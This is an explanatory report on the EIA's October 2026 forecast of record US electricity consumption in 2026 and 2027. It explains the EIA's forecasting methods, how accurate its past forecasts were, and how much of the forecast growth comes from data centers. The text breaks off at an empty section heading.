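# The EIA's October 2026 forecast of record US electricity use and the role of data centers

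## What did the EIA forecast, and what makes it a record?

On October 6, 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, forecast that US electricity use would reach record highs in 2026 and 2027. Consumption was already a record 4,195 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 2025. The EIA expected it to rise to 4,288 billion kWh in 2026 and 4,356 billion kWh in 2027, according to a Reuters report published in Brazil by Folha de S.Paulo as *Consumo de energia nos EUA deve bater recordes em 2026 e 2027* (2026). Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) gives the growth rates as 2.2% and 1.6%. Reuters attributed the rise mainly to data centers for artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency, and also to homes and businesses using more electricity and less fossil fuel for heating and transport. The EIA has since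 revised the figures in its November edition.

The forecast is part of the Short-Term Energy Outlook (STEO), a monthly publication that also covers oil, gas, coal and energy prices. The 2026 editions forecast through the end of 2027. The EIA prepares the STEO under the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 and a defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. The October edition of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) states that, by law, the agency's data, analyses and forecasts need no approval from any other officer or employee of the government, so they do not represent the views of the Department of Energy. The agency finalized the inputs to the October edition on October 1 and did not specifically account for market events after that day.

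### Energy and power

A kilowatt-hour is the energy a 1,000-watt heater uses in one hour. A billion kilowatt-hours make one terawatt-hour, the unit used in many other forecasts. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and for large users and power plants it is usually measured in gigawatts (GW), each equal to one million kilowatts. Developers describe data centers by their power, so comparing them with the EIA's annual energy totals requires a conversion.

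The forecast electricity use of 4,288 billion kWh in 2026 would average about 490 GW over the year's 8,760 hours. The average is 479 GW for 2025 and 497 GW for 2027. The forecast increase from 2025 to 2027, 161 billion kWh, is equivalent to about 18 GW of new demand running day and night. A data center campus with a constant demand of 1 GW would use 8.76 billion kWh in a year, about 0.2% of the national total.

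Demand varies widely around the average. EEI (2026), the trade association of investor-owned electric companies, reported a record output of 100,996 gigawatt-hours in one week of the summer of 2026, when a heat dome sat over much of the central and eastern United States. That averages about 600 GW, which EEI put at roughly 22% above an average week, and demand on the hottest afternoons must have been higher still. Utilities and grid operators need enough capacity for those hours. Annual consumption is a reasonable guide to electricity sales and fuel use, but a poor guide to whether there are enough power plants for the hour of highest demand. Because a brief heat wave can set the peak, a year could bring record consumption without a new peak, or the reverse.

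### Consumption, sales, generation and load

The EIA publishes several national electricity totals, and they differ by more than a year's growth. These are the ones for 2025:

| Measure | What it covers | 2025 (billion kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Retail sales | Electricity that suppliers sell to residential, commercial, industrial and transport customers | 4,058 |
| Direct use | Electricity that a site generates and consumes itself | 137 |
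| Total consumption | Retail sales plus direct use | 4,195 |
| Total generation | Net output of power plants of 1 megawatt or more | 4,425 |

The sales figure comes from the EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026), and the generation figure comes from the November edition of its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). Direct use here is consumption minus sales, and it agrees with the share of about 3.3% in the EIA's *Use of electricity*.

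Most direct use takes place in factories, particularly pulp, paper and lumber mills, which run combined heat and power plants that supply steam and electricity to the same site. The EIA defines direct use as electricity that the consumer or an affiliate produces, and that supports a service or industrial process in the same facility or group of facilities. The EIA's *Sales and Direct Use of Electricity to Ultimate Customers* also counts electricity that passes to an adjacent or co-located facility when the EIA has no revenue information for the transaction. A data center with its own gas turbines, or one that draws power from a plant next door, could therefore add to direct use without adding to commercial sales. The national figures show no surge in direct use so far. It fell from 171 billion kWh in 2000 to 135 billion in 2024, and the 2025 figure is only slightly higher.

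The September edition of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) shows how the measures get mixed up. Its text forecast electricity sales of 4,135 billion kWh in 2026 and 4,211 billion in 2027, but in the same paragraph called the 2027 figure "total electricity consumption". News reports cited that edition's total for 2026, which was 4,270 billion kWh. Both 2026 numbers were right, because the 135 billion kWh between them is direct use, which the EIA includes in the total but not in sales. But a reader who compared September's 4,135 with October's 4,288 would conclude that the EIA had raised its forecast by 153 billion kWh in a month, when the like-for-like increase was 18 billion.

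Generation is larger than consumption because some electricity never reaches a customer. According to the EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2025), power plants of all kinds produced 4,304 billion kWh in 2024, imports exceeded exports by 14 billion kWh, and sales and direct use totaled 4,098 billion kWh. The EIA reports the remaining 220 billion kWh, about 5% of generation, as transmission and distribution losses and "unaccounted for" electricity. Nobody meters that quantity directly. The EIA calculates it by subtracting end use and exports from generation and imports, so it also includes any errors in those figures.

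The EIA also gives two figures for generation. In November it expected the electric power sector to generate almost 4,390 billion kWh in 2026, and total generation, which also includes plants at factories and commercial sites, to reach 4,539 billion kWh. Neither is comparable with the October figure of 4,288 billion kWh for consumption.

Load is the demand on a grid. For grid regions such as Texas, the EIA measures it in the STEO as "net energy for load", which is roughly the energy a grid has to supply, including line losses. Load usually grows at about the same rate as consumption.

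All these figures leave out electricity from small solar installations, so the 4,288 billion kWh is a slight undercount of what Americans use. The EIA's generation statistics cover only plants of at least 1 megawatt, which excludes solar panels on houses and most other buildings, and a household that uses power from its own panels buys less from its utility. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey includes this solar output in *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP*, using a separate EIA series. He writes that it mattered little in earlier years but is now large and growing fast.

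### The 2026 figures by customer class

Reuters also reported the EIA's October forecast of 2026 electricity sales to the three large customer classes. The commercial class, which covers offices, shops, schools and similar buildings, includes most data centers.

| Customer class | Forecast sales in 2026 (billion kWh) | Highest earlier year (billion kWh) | Forecast growth over 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
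| Residential | 1,541 | 1,515 (2025) | 1.7% |
| Commercial | 1,549 | 1,493 (2025) | 3.7% |
| Industrial | 1,055 | 1,064 (2000) | 1.2% |

These add up to 4,145 billion kWh. Transport, mostly public transit, adds about 7 billion, and direct use makes up the rest of the 4,288 billion total. Utilities record electric car charging under the class of customer that owns the socket, not under transport.

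On these figures, commercial customers would buy more electricity than households for the first time in a series that begins in 1949. The margin is 8 billion kWh, about half of one percent. In May the EIA expected the two classes to be about level in 2026 and commercial sales to pull ahead in 2027, Facilities Dive reported. By July it expected commercial sales to pull ahead in 2026, according to the Reuters story in *US Power Use To Beat Record Highs In 2026 And 2027*, a digest by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Commercial sales were already ahead in the 12 months to June 2026, when the EIA counted 1,517 billion kWh, against 1,511 billion for residential sales. A year earlier, residential sales had been ahead by 36 billion kWh.

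Households have bought more electricity than any other class of customer only since the mid-1990s. In 1949, industry bought 123 of the 255 billion kWh that utilities sold, nearly half. Industrial and residential sales were nearly equal in the early 1990s, and commercial sales passed industrial sales in 1998.

The boundary between commercial and industrial customers is also less clear than it appears in the table. Some utilities classify customers by industry code and others by size of demand or tariff, so a customer can move from one class to the other when its utility changes its practice. The EIA warns that many of the changes in commercial and industrial sales since 2023 result from better reporting of data centers and cryptocurrency mines, but it does not say how large the effect is. Reclassification cannot account for most of the commercial growth, because industrial sales also rose,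 from 1,020 billion kWh in 2022 to 1,042 billion in 2025. It does make year-to-year growth in either class less certain than their combined growth.

The EIA's October forecast for industrial sales in 2026 is 9 billion kWh below the record of 1,064 billion kWh, set in 2000. Enerdata reports that the EIA expected industrial sales to grow by 2.7% in 2027, which would bring them to a record of about 1,083 billion kWh. Commercial sales would grow by 2.8% that year, to about 1,592 billion kWh. Subtracting both from the forecast total for 2027 leaves residential sales almost unchanged from 2026.

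### Three-quarters of a century of growth

For most of the period since the Second World War, US electricity use set a record almost every year. The EIA counts only 12 years between 1950 and 2025 in which consumption fell, and 9 of those came after 2007. The other three were 1974, 1982 and 2001, according to annual figures in the EIA's *Electricity End Use, 1949-2011*. Each time, consumption passed its old peak the next year, so it set a record in 55 of the 58 years from 1950 to 2007. When population, income and the stock of buildings and machines all grow, electricity use will usually reach a new high even if each person and business uses no more than before.

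The speed of growth did change over those decades. The rates below are compound annual growth in total consumption. Up to 1989 they cover only sales, because the EIA's series has no figures for direct use before that year.

| Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1949–1959 | 9.8% |
| 1959–1969 | 7.3% |
| 1969–1979 | 4.7% |
| 1979–1989 | 2.5% |
| 1989–1999 | 2.4% |
| 1999–2009 | 0.7% |
| 2009–2019 | 0.6% |
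| 2019–2025 | 1.0% |
| 2025–2027 (October forecast) | 1.9% |

Electricity consumption doubled in a little over seven years at the pace of the 1950s, but would have taken about a century to double at the pace of the 2000s. The forecast growth rate of 1.9% is nearly double the 2019–2025 rate and about three times the 2010s rate, but still below the rates of the 1980s and 1990s.

Until 1973, Koomey writes, electricity use grew faster than the economy because households and firms were still taking up new electrical equipment. It then grew almost exactly in step with gross domestic product (GDP) until the mid-1990s, and more slowly than GDP after that. According to EIA's *U.S. economy and electricity demand growth are linked, but relationship is changing* (2013), growth slowed because population growth was slowing, most homes already had the major appliances, new appliances used less electricity,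 and the economy was shifting toward industries that need less energy. In EIA's example, a new refrigerator in 2013 used less than a third as much electricity as one from the late 1970s, even though it was bigger.

Industrial sales fell more abruptly, from 1,064 billion kWh in 2000 to 997 billion in 2001, and were down to 917 billion in the recession year of 2009. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2012* (2012) attributed the decline to competition from overseas manufacturers and a shift within US manufacturing toward consumer goods that take less energy to make. The EIA's *After more than a decade of little change* (2025) explained that the wider move from manufacturing to services also held down electricity use, because service businesses tend to use less energy.

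Together these forces offset nearly all the added demand from a growing population and economy. Consumption was 3,864 billion kWh in 2017, slightly below the 3,890 billion of 2007. Few people in the industry had experienced such a long pause in growth; even the oil crises of the 1970s had interrupted it for only a year. In 2013 the EIA expected no sharp rebound "absent a very rapid introduction of some new electricity-using device", and suggested that electric vehicles might be one.

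EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026) reports that load grew by 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019 and by about 1.7% a year between 2020 and 2025. The agency attributes the faster growth to data centers, which it had not mentioned in 2013.

Growth did accelerate between the EIA's two periods, but the choice of years makes the change look larger. Total consumption fell by 2.5% in 2020, when the pandemic closed offices and factories. That drop falls between the two periods, so the comparison leaves it out but includes the recovery from it in the second period. From 2019 to 2025, consumption grew by 1.0% a year, which is still faster than the earlier rate of 0.1% but well below 1.7%. Most of the acceleration came in 2024 and 2025, when consumption grew by 2.5% and 2.1%.

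### The strongest four years since 2000

When the EIA first published forecasts for 2027, in January 2026, it said in a press release that it expected the strongest four-year growth in electricity use since 2000 and the first run of four annual increases since 2007 (EIA, 2026). The four years are 2024 to 2027, with 2023 as the base. In *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027*, DiSavino (2026) reported for Reuters that the EIA's totals were 4,198 billion kWh for 2025, 4,256 billion for 2026 and 4,364 billion for 2027.

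The agency's historical data support both parts of the claim. Consumption in 2023 was 4,011 billion kWh, so the January forecast implied an increase of 8.8% by 2027. Between 1996 and 2000, consumption rose 10.4%, from 3,254 to 3,592 billion kWh. The largest increase over any four-year period ending after 2000 was 7.7%, from 1997 to 2001, and the increase over the four years to 2024 was 6.6%. After later revisions, the October forecast of 4,356 billion kWh for 2027 still implies an increase of 8.6%, which is enough for the first part to hold. On the second part, consumption rose every year from 2002 to 2007 and has not risen for more than three years in a row since then.

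The base year also makes growth look stronger in this comparison. Consumption fell by 1.4% in 2023, mainly because residential sales dropped by 59 billion kWh. Average growth to 2027 is 2.1% a year when measured from 2023, but 1.4% when measured from the higher total of 2022. The rate for 1996–2000, which had no such dip at the start, was 2.5%. The EIA's statement is accurate, but a good part of the 8.6% increase is recovery from the 2023 decline.

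Comparing growth in electricity use with economic growth is a firmer test. The October edition assumes GDP growth of 2.1% in 2026 and forecasts a 2.2% rise in electricity consumption, so the two would grow together, as they did between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s. In 2013 the EIA did not expect a sustained return to that pattern. Koomey, who calls the change a "recoupling", finds that electricity use grew by 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025 when rooftop solar is included. He warns that one or two years do not make a trend, and he sees no evidence of "explosive" growth nationally. The October forecast for 2027 gives his caution some support, because it shows GDP growing by 2.6% and electricity use by only 1.6%.

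A single year's growth is hard to interpret because weather also affects electricity use. Consumption rose by 139 billion kWh in 2018, 1.5 times the increase the EIA forecast for 2026, then fell by 49 billion kWh in 2019. Data centers contributed little to the 2018 rise. EIA data show a record that year for cooling degree days, a measure of hot weather used to estimate the need for air conditioning. The summer of 2026 was also hot, and in November the EIA named the heat as one reason for the year's record generation. It expected milder summer weather to lower residential demand in 2027. Weather therefore explains some of the 2.2% growth in 2026 and some of the slowdown that follows.

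The monthly sales data help to separate the two. In the first half of 2026, before most of the summer heat, total sales were only 1.2% higher than a year earlier. To reach the October forecast for the full year, they would have to grow by about 3.3% in the second half. Residential sales fell by 0.6% in those six months, while commercial sales, in the same weather, rose by 3.3%.

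## How does the EIA make the forecast, and how accurate have earlier ones been?

The EIA uses regression equations to distinguish the effect of weather from other causes of growth. The equations estimate from past data how much electricity sales change when temperature, income or prices change. There are separate equations for each class of customer and each part of the country. Analysts then adjust the results by hand, and much of the expected growth from new data centers probably enters the forecast through these adjustments.

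The electricity equations are a small part of the STEO's forecasting system. In a 2019 presentation, *Estimating Re-fitting Frequencies for Short-term Energy Models*, EIA staff members Lent and George counted 442 statistical models behind the STEO's forecasts for all fuels. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook Retail Electricity Sales Module* (2023) is the fullest public account of the models for electricity sales.

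### From utility surveys to a national total

About 500 utilities and retail suppliers tell the EIA each month how much electricity they sold to each class of customer. About 1,100 smaller utilities report only once a year, usually without a breakdown by class, and the EIA estimates their monthly sales from the larger companies' reports. Because monthly figures take time to arrive, the agency estimates sales for the most recent months from EEI's weekly output data, whose regions only roughly match the EIA's. An October forecast is therefore based partly on estimates of that summer's sales.

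The equations cover the nine census divisions, the groups of states that the Census Bureau uses for its statistics. The EIA treats Alaska and Hawaii as one area, separate from the rest of the Pacific division, which makes ten areas. Each area has four classes of customer, so there are about 40 equations.

| Customer class | What the equation forecasts | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Residential | Average use per customer | Electricity price, consumer prices, disposable income, cooling and heating degree days |
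| Commercial | Total sales | The same five, plus private-sector employment |
| Industrial | Total sales | Electricity price, consumer prices, natural gas price, industrial production |
| Transport | Total sales | Private-sector employment, month of the year |

Degree days measure how far each day's average temperature lies from 65°F. A day that averages 80°F counts as 15 cooling degree days, and a day that averages 40°F counts as 25 heating degree days. The EIA takes the historical data and the forecasts from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). It weights each state by its current population, so a division's average rises when people move to hotter states, even if the climate does not change.

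The sales equations account for economic growth through income, employment and industrial production, not GDP. These inputs come from a commercial model of the US economy, which the EIA reruns with its own energy price forecasts so that the economic and energy forecasts agree. For industry, the EIA uses a production index that gives the most weight to the industries that buy the most electricity. Chemicals, primary metals and food account for nearly half of industrial electricity purchases.

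The EIA forecasts total commercial sales rather than use per customer, because the number of commercial customers can jump when utilities reclassify them. It adds a marker to the industrial equations for certain years in which large customers changed class.

The agency adds up the classes in each area, then adds up the areas to get national retail sales. The electricity supply module, a separate part of the system, forecasts direct use, which is the rest of total consumption.

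### How a warmer summer changes the forecast

The EIA publishes neither the coefficients of its equations nor their exact form. A residential equation that fits its description would look like this for one area:

qₜ = a + b₁Pₜ + b₂Yₜ + b₃Cₜ + b₄Hₜ + b₅Cₜ₋₁ + b₆Hₜ₋₁ + b₇qₜ₋₁ + sₜ + eₜ

Here qₜ is the average customer's use in month t. Pₜ is the price of electricity and Yₜ is disposable income, both adjusted for inflation. Cₜ and Hₜ are cooling and heating degree days. Cₜ₋₁ and Hₜ₋₁ are the same measures for the month before, which matter because many utilities bill on cycles that straddle two calendar months. qₜ₋₁ is the previous month's use, sₜ is a seasonal adjustment for the month of the year, and eₜ is the error. The EIA estimates a and b₁ to b₇ from past data. Multiplying qₜ by the number of customers gives residential sales.

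Suppose an area has 20 million customers and every day in July is 2°F warmer than normal. If all those days average above 65°F, the month gains 2 × 31 = 62 cooling degree days. Suppose also that each cooling degree day adds 1 kWh to the average customer's use that month (b₃) and, because of late billing, 0.2 kWh the next month (b₅). These values are invented but realistic in size. July use rises by 62 kWh per customer, or 1.24 billion kWh for the area, and August use rises by 12.4 kWh per customer, or about 0.25 billion kWh. Even without any carry-over through last month's use (b₇ set to zero), the total is about 1.5 billion kWh, as much as a data center with a constant demand of 170 megawatts uses in a year.

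EIA calls weather the most important factor in residential sales and describes the response to price as often "relatively insignificant". Price also has no statistically significant effect in most of the equations for commercial sales. A large rise in electricity prices would therefore do little to lower the forecast. That may be right over a year or two, since few people replace an air conditioner because of one high bill, but customers have more ways to respond if high prices last.

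In the June 2025 edition, for example, the EIA expected a cooler summer than in 2024 and therefore slightly lower electricity use per household, according to CleanTechnica's *U.S. Residential Electricity Bills Could Increase Slightly This Summer* (2025). It still forecast that the average monthly bill would rise from $173 to $178, because higher prices would more than offset the lower use.

### Data centers in a model of past data

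Nothing in the commercial equation directly represents data centers. The EIA's 2023 documentation doesn't mention them, and its closest reference is to computers and other equipment in office buildings. The economic inputs are poor substitutes because opening a large data center barely changes regional employment or income. Such a center can use as much electricity as a small city while employing a few hundred people.

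Most of the equations include the previous month's sales, but that term cannot keep a new data center's electricity use in the forecast for long. Suppose a data center opens and adds 100 million kWh a month, and the coefficient on last month's sales is 0.6. The equation carries over 60 million kWh of the increase in the first month of the forecast, 36 million in the second, and less than 5 million by the sixth. Without an adjustment, the equation would bring sales back toward the level that weather, prices and employment explain.

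Re-estimating the coefficients on newer data would help, though slowly, because most of the sample would still come from before the boom. Lent and George reported that in 2019, 35% of the STEO's models had last been re-estimated before 2017. They tested how quickly the coefficients changed by fitting each model to many overlapping ten-year periods. In most models of electricity demand and prices, the coefficients changed so slowly that Lent and George recommended re-estimating them only every three years, and suggested giving these models lower priority when staff were short. They recommended re-estimating every 6 to 12 months where a market was changing structurally, as the market for commercial electricity is now. The EIA has not published how often it currently re-estimates its equations for commercial sales.

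Analysts can also adjust the model's results manually. Most of the equations have an "add factor", an amount that analysts can add or subtract when the model leaves something out. The EIA's documentation gives long power outages and extreme weather as examples. The agency has clearly used its judgment about data centers as well. RBN Energy reported that in June 2024 the EIA raised its consumption forecasts from the month before to account for data center demand. The EIA wrote that its February 2026 forecast reflected the latest load forecasts from PJM and ERCOT, the grid operators for the mid-Atlantic region and most of Texas, along with forecasts of the economy and the weather.

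The revisions for Texas show how much these judgments can matter. In July 2025 the EIA expected demand in ERCOT to grow by 7% in 2025 and 14% in 2026, when some large data centers and cryptocurrency mines would come online, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Late that year it cut its forecast for 2026 growth from 15.7% to 9.6% in a single month, Utility Dive reported. The EIA must have changed its view of how much new load would connect, and when, because no ordinary change in the outlook for weather or employment could account for a cut that large.

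The grid operators' forecasts give the EIA information that its equations lack, since the operators deal with the companies that want to connect. The forecasts also include the operators' own judgments. PJM (2025) describes its load forecast as the output of a model plus "non-model adjustments". The EIA may then accept, reduce or delay the growth in that forecast. The EIA does not say in its public documentation which of these it does, or how many billion kWh it adds for data centers in any region.

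The EIA documents the regression part of its forecast well, but not the part that matters most for data centers. PJM's territory includes parts of four census divisions, so the EIA has to divide PJM's expected growth among several sets of sales equations, and it has not explained how. It may also count some growth twice. Recent sales already include the data centers that have opened, and an adjustment based on an operator's forecast could include some of them again. EIA analysts presumably check for this, but an outsider cannot reproduce the calculation.

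### Matching supply to demand

The EIA forecasts electricity sales first, then uses that demand forecast to work out how much electricity power plants must generate, according to its *Short-Term Energy Outlook Model Documentation* (2014). Since August 2019 it has forecast generation for 12 supply regions that mostly follow the boundaries of grid operators, but it kept the census divisions for sales (EIA, 2019).

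The agency then forecasts which plants will run, using UPLAN, an outside model of the power market that also gives wholesale prices. EIA's *Regional Short-Term Energy Model (RSTEM) Overview* describes an older in-house model that illustrates the principle. It started with a typical pattern of hourly demand for each month and region. It then ranked generators by operating cost, mostly fuel, and ran the cheapest first until supply met demand. Plants could serve other regions on the same interconnected grid, within transmission, environmental and engineering limits. Nuclear and hydroelectric output came from separate forecasts.

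The EIA takes existing plants from its monthly inventory of generators and adds the projects that utilities and developers report to it, rather than using either model to calculate which plants will be built. Because plants take so long to plan, build and connect, the EIA considers it unlikely that much unreported capacity will open before the end of 2027. It therefore used the same plants in a March 2026 scenario with faster demand growth.

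Reported projects can still be delayed. Agovic's master's thesis on the STEO's errors, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting* (2026), found that the EIA's forecasts of solar capacity a year ahead were off by 7.7% on average and tended to be too high. Wind forecasts were off by only 1.3% on average, though the errors were larger in some years. In January 2019, the EIA expected wind capacity to grow from 96 to 107 GW by the end of the year, but later lowered the forecast.

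Because demand comes first in this sequence, a shortage of power plants would hardly reduce forecast consumption. It would raise forecast prices, but forecast sales depend only weakly on price. The figures of 4,288 and 4,356 billion kWh are best understood as forecasts of what customers will want to use, assuming the grid can supply it. If a utility could not connect a data center on time, the EIA would have to account for the delay in its demand forecast.

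### What the October forecast holds fixed

The EIA assumes near-normal weather because nobody can forecast a heat wave a year ahead. The October edition assumes that national average temperatures in the winter of 2026–27 will be about the same as in the previous winter and close to the average of the past ten winters. If the summer of 2027 were as hot as 2026's, residential sales would probably exceed the forecast even if the EIA were right about everything else.

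The electricity forecast also assumes that GDP growth will rise from 2.1% in 2026 to 2.6% in 2027, amid a severe disruption of oil supplies from the Middle East. EIA assumed that oil flows would remain constrained through the end of 2026 and that exports from the region would generally increase over the forecast period. In one month it raised its forecast of the average price of Brent crude oil in 2027 by 14%, to $84 a barrel. Little US electricity comes from oil, so the main risk to electricity use is that a longer disruption could slow growth in the economy, industrial production and employment.

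The EIA applied its October 1 cutoff for inputs strictly. The forecast included an exchange of oil from the US strategic reserve that the government announced on September 29, but left out any additional supply from a G7 announcement on October 2. If news about a large data center had come out after October 1, the EIA would not have included it until the November edition.

The EIA publishes a single number for each month, quarter and year, with no range around it. Agovic points out that users may therefore put equal trust in forecasts that differ greatly in accuracy. The EIA made an exception for crude oil in 2019, when it showed a 95% confidence band for the price, based on trading in oil options. Electricity consumption has no comparable market, but a range could be based on past forecast errors instead.

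### Forecasts for 2024, 2025 and 2026

The table compares the growth rates that the EIA forecast before January 2026 with actual growth, or with the EIA's latest estimate if the year is not over. It uses growth rates because the EIA revises its totals for past years. RBN Energy reported the June 2024 forecasts, BIC Magazine reported those from July 2025, and the American Public Power Association reported those from another 2025 edition. Utility Dive reported the two forecasts of generation.

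| Edition | Measure | Year | Forecast growth | Outcome or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Total consumption | 2024 | 3% | 2.5% |
| June 2024 | Total consumption | 2025 | 2% | 2.1% |
| June 2024 | Commercial sales | 2025 | 1% | 2.9% |
| June 2025 | Commercial sales | 2025 | 3% | 2.9% |
| June 2025 | Commercial sales | 2026 | 5% | 3.7% |
| July 2025 | Retail sales | 2025 | 2.2% | 2.1% |
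| July 2025 | Retail sales | 2026 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Another 2025 edition | Retail sales | 2026 | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Late 2025 | Generation | 2026 | 3% | 2.6% |
| One month later | Generation | 2026 | Below 2% | 2.6% |

The 2026 estimates come from the October 2026 edition, except for generation, which comes from the November edition. Some of the forecasts are rounded to the nearest whole percent, so the error for total consumption in 2024 could be anywhere from almost zero to a full percentage point.

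These forecasts were fairly accurate at the national level. In June 2024 the EIA expected 2% growth in 2025, and consumption grew by 2.1%. Its July 2025 forecast for 2026 is within about a tenth of a percentage point of the latest estimate. Some forecasts were easier to get right, however, because they were published in June or July for the same year, when several months had already passed.

The forecasts for commercial customers, the class with most of the data centers, were much less accurate than those for the national total. In June 2024 the EIA expected commercial sales to grow by only 1% in 2025, about a third of the actual rate. Its forecast of the national total was still nearly right because sales to the other classes together grew more slowly than it expected. A year later it forecast 5% commercial growth for 2026, or about 75 billion kWh on top of 2025 commercial sales, but it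 now expects about 56 billion. The 19 billion kWh difference is equivalent to 2.2 GW of data centers running all year.

The EIA's forecasts for 2026 also became less accurate before they improved. In late 2025 it cut its forecast of growth in generation from 3% to less than 2%, mainly because it expected less new demand in Texas. By January it expected electricity use to grow by only 1% in 2026, according to OK Energy Today's *EIA—Data Centers fuel strongest 4-year growth in US electricity demand* (2026). The latest estimates are much closer to what it had expected in the summer of 2025. The cut for Texas may still have been right, because extra air conditioning during the hot summer of 2026 may have hidden a shortfall elsewhere. The match between the summer 2025 forecast and the latest estimates is therefore probably due in part to luck.

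### The typical error and the growth now forecast

Three years of forecasts are too few to establish a typical error, but there are two longer studies. Sanders, Manfredo and Boris (2008), in *Accuracy and efficiency in the U.S. Department of Energy's short-term supply forecasts*, examined forecasts of oil, gas, coal and electricity supply one quarter ahead. The forecasts were generally more accurate than a naive method and showed little evidence of bias, though some errors tended to repeat. The EIA predicted whether supply would rise or fall better than chance, but generally no better than the naive method. One quarter is much shorter than the 15 months from October 2026 to the end of 2027.

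Agovic examined forecasts up to two years ahead from 245 monthly editions, published from August 2004 to December 2024. Forecasts of total generation by the electric power sector, which is closely related to consumption, were off by 3.3% on average at 12 months. The errors were far larger for generation from natural gas (10.9%) and coal (12.2%). Many of the electricity series showed little bias, so the EIA was about as likely to be too high as too low. Forecasts of wholesale electricity prices were much less accurate, with average errors of 68% to 88% in the three markets studied.

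The EIA's error in forecasting total generation grows only slightly as it looks further ahead. Agovic also used a score that measures how far outcomes fall from a range of likely values based on past errors. For total generation, this score averages 2.3% over the first six months and 2.6% over the full two years, while for crude oil production it rises from 2.8% to 4.4%. Most of the uncertainty about a month's generation is therefore present even a few months ahead, as one would expect if weather is the main cause.

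The 3.3% figure applies to individual months. An annual total should be more accurate because weather errors mostly cancel out over a year, as when a mild January offsets a hot July. Errors about the economy or the pace of data center construction do not cancel out this way, because a project that opens six months late lowers sales in all six months. If the errors in different months were unrelated, the typical annual error would be 3.3% divided by the square root of 12, or about 1%. If every month were wrong in the same direction and by the same amount, it would remain 3.3%. The typical annual error is probably between the two, and nearer to 1% in a year without a recession or another large shock.

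Even a 1% error in the 2027 forecast would be about 44 billion kWh, nearly two-thirds of the expected increase of 68 billion. The forecast growth of 1.6% could easily turn out to be 0.6% or 2.6%. The study period is also a poor guide to errors about data centers, because demand was nearly flat for most of it and a forecast of little change was usually close. The forecast of a new record is safer than the forecast of the growth rate. Consumption in 2027 would have to fall 3.7% short of the forecast to drop below the 2025 level, and a shortfall of that size is larger than the average error for a single month.

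## How much of the growth comes from data centers?

Data centers probably account for about two-thirds of the growth in US electricity use that the EIA forecast for 2025 to 2027, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from a little under half to about 85%. It has to be inferred because the STEO's sector totals don't list data centers separately.

The EIA has cited computing as a cause of growth all year, but the other causes it cites have changed. In January it called demand from large computing centers "the driving factor". In September it named data center development and more manufacturing. In November it attributed the record generation of 2026 to commercial demand and the hot summer. A 2025 edition of the forecast, quoted by the American Public Power Association, listed data centers, electrification and manufacturing. Reuters' October report, published by Folha de S.Paulo, put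 AI and cryptocurrency data centers first and electrification second, and did not mention factories or weather. None of these accounts quantified any cause.

### Growth by class of customer

The table shows forecast growth in electricity sales to each class of customer. The 2026 figures are the October forecast minus 2025 sales, and the 2027 figures are based on the growth rates that Enerdata reported for that year.

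| Forecast growth (billion kWh) | 2026 | 2027 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 56 | 43 | 99 |
| Industrial | 13 | 28 | 41 |
| Residential, transport and direct use | 24 | −3 | 21 |
| Total consumption | 93 | 68 | 161 |

Residential sales alone grow by 26 billion kWh in 2026, and a small fall in direct use and rounding account for the difference.

Commercial customers account for about 60% of the growth in both years, but the share from data centers could be higher or lower.

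Other commercial buildings still use far more electricity than data centers do. If data centers used about 234 billion kWh in 2025, an estimate explained below, and utilities counted all of it as commercial, then offices, shops, schools and other buildings used about 1,260 billion. A 1% change in these other buildings' use is about 13 billion kWh, nearly a quarter of the commercial growth forecast for 2026. Data centers would account for 43 billion kWh of that growth if other buildings used 1% more because of hot weather or new construction, and 69 billion if better lighting and cooling equipment cut other buildings' use by 1%.

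Some data center growth also falls outside the commercial class, because utilities bill some data centers and cryptocurrency mines as industrial customers. In its May edition, quoted by Facilities Dive, the EIA said that commercial and industrial demand were both growing fastest in the region around Texas, "driven by data center and manufacturing growth". It did not say how much of the data center or manufacturing growth fell in each class.

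Data centers that generate their own power would mostly add to direct use, not to sales. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites a study by the research firm Cleanview that found a third of planned data centers would have their own power supply on site, or "behind the meter". The October figures leave about 136 billion kWh for direct use in 2026, 1 billion less than in 2025. The EIA evidently expected few such data centers to be running by the end of the year, or expected other direct use to fall.

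### Heat, factories and electrification

The hot summer probably explains much of the growth in household use in 2026. Households bought 4 billion kWh less in the first half of the year than in the first half of 2025, so they would have to buy about 30 billion kWh more in the second half than a year earlier to reach the October forecast. The numbers of homes and electric cars don't change that abruptly.

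Heat may not explain all 30 billion, though. The EIA expected milder summer weather in 2027, yet its forecast implies only a slight fall in residential sales. Either it expected other growth in household use to offset most of the drop from milder weather, or the heat added less than it appears to have.

Commercial sales depend less on the weather. If they kept growing at the 3.3% rate of the first half, they would gain about 49 billion kWh over the full year, 7 billion less than the EIA forecast. Summer air conditioning or data centers that opened after June could account for the difference.

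The hot summer raises growth in 2026 and lowers it in 2027, so the change over both years is a better basis than either year alone for estimating how much each cause contributes.

Industrial use grows by 41 billion kWh over those two years, a quarter of the total increase. Industrial sales grew by only 0.7% in 2025, according to Enerdata, and most of the expected acceleration comes in 2027. The EIA also assumes faster economic growth that year, which would raise its industrial forecast even if no data centers opened. Manufacturing is probably the largest cause of growth after data centers, but some of the 41 billion kWh will go to data centers and cryptocurrency mines.

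Electrification makes a smaller net contribution. Most people charge electric cars at home, and many heat pumps replace gas or oil furnaces in homes, but residential sales grow by only about 23 billion kWh over the two years, including sales to new households. A million electric cars, each driven 12,000 miles a year at 0.3 kWh per mile, would use 3.6 billion kWh, about as much as one data center with a constant demand of 410 megawatts. The gross effect of electrification could be larger, because more efficient appliances and rooftop solar panels reduce the amount of electricity households buy.

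### How much electricity data centers use now

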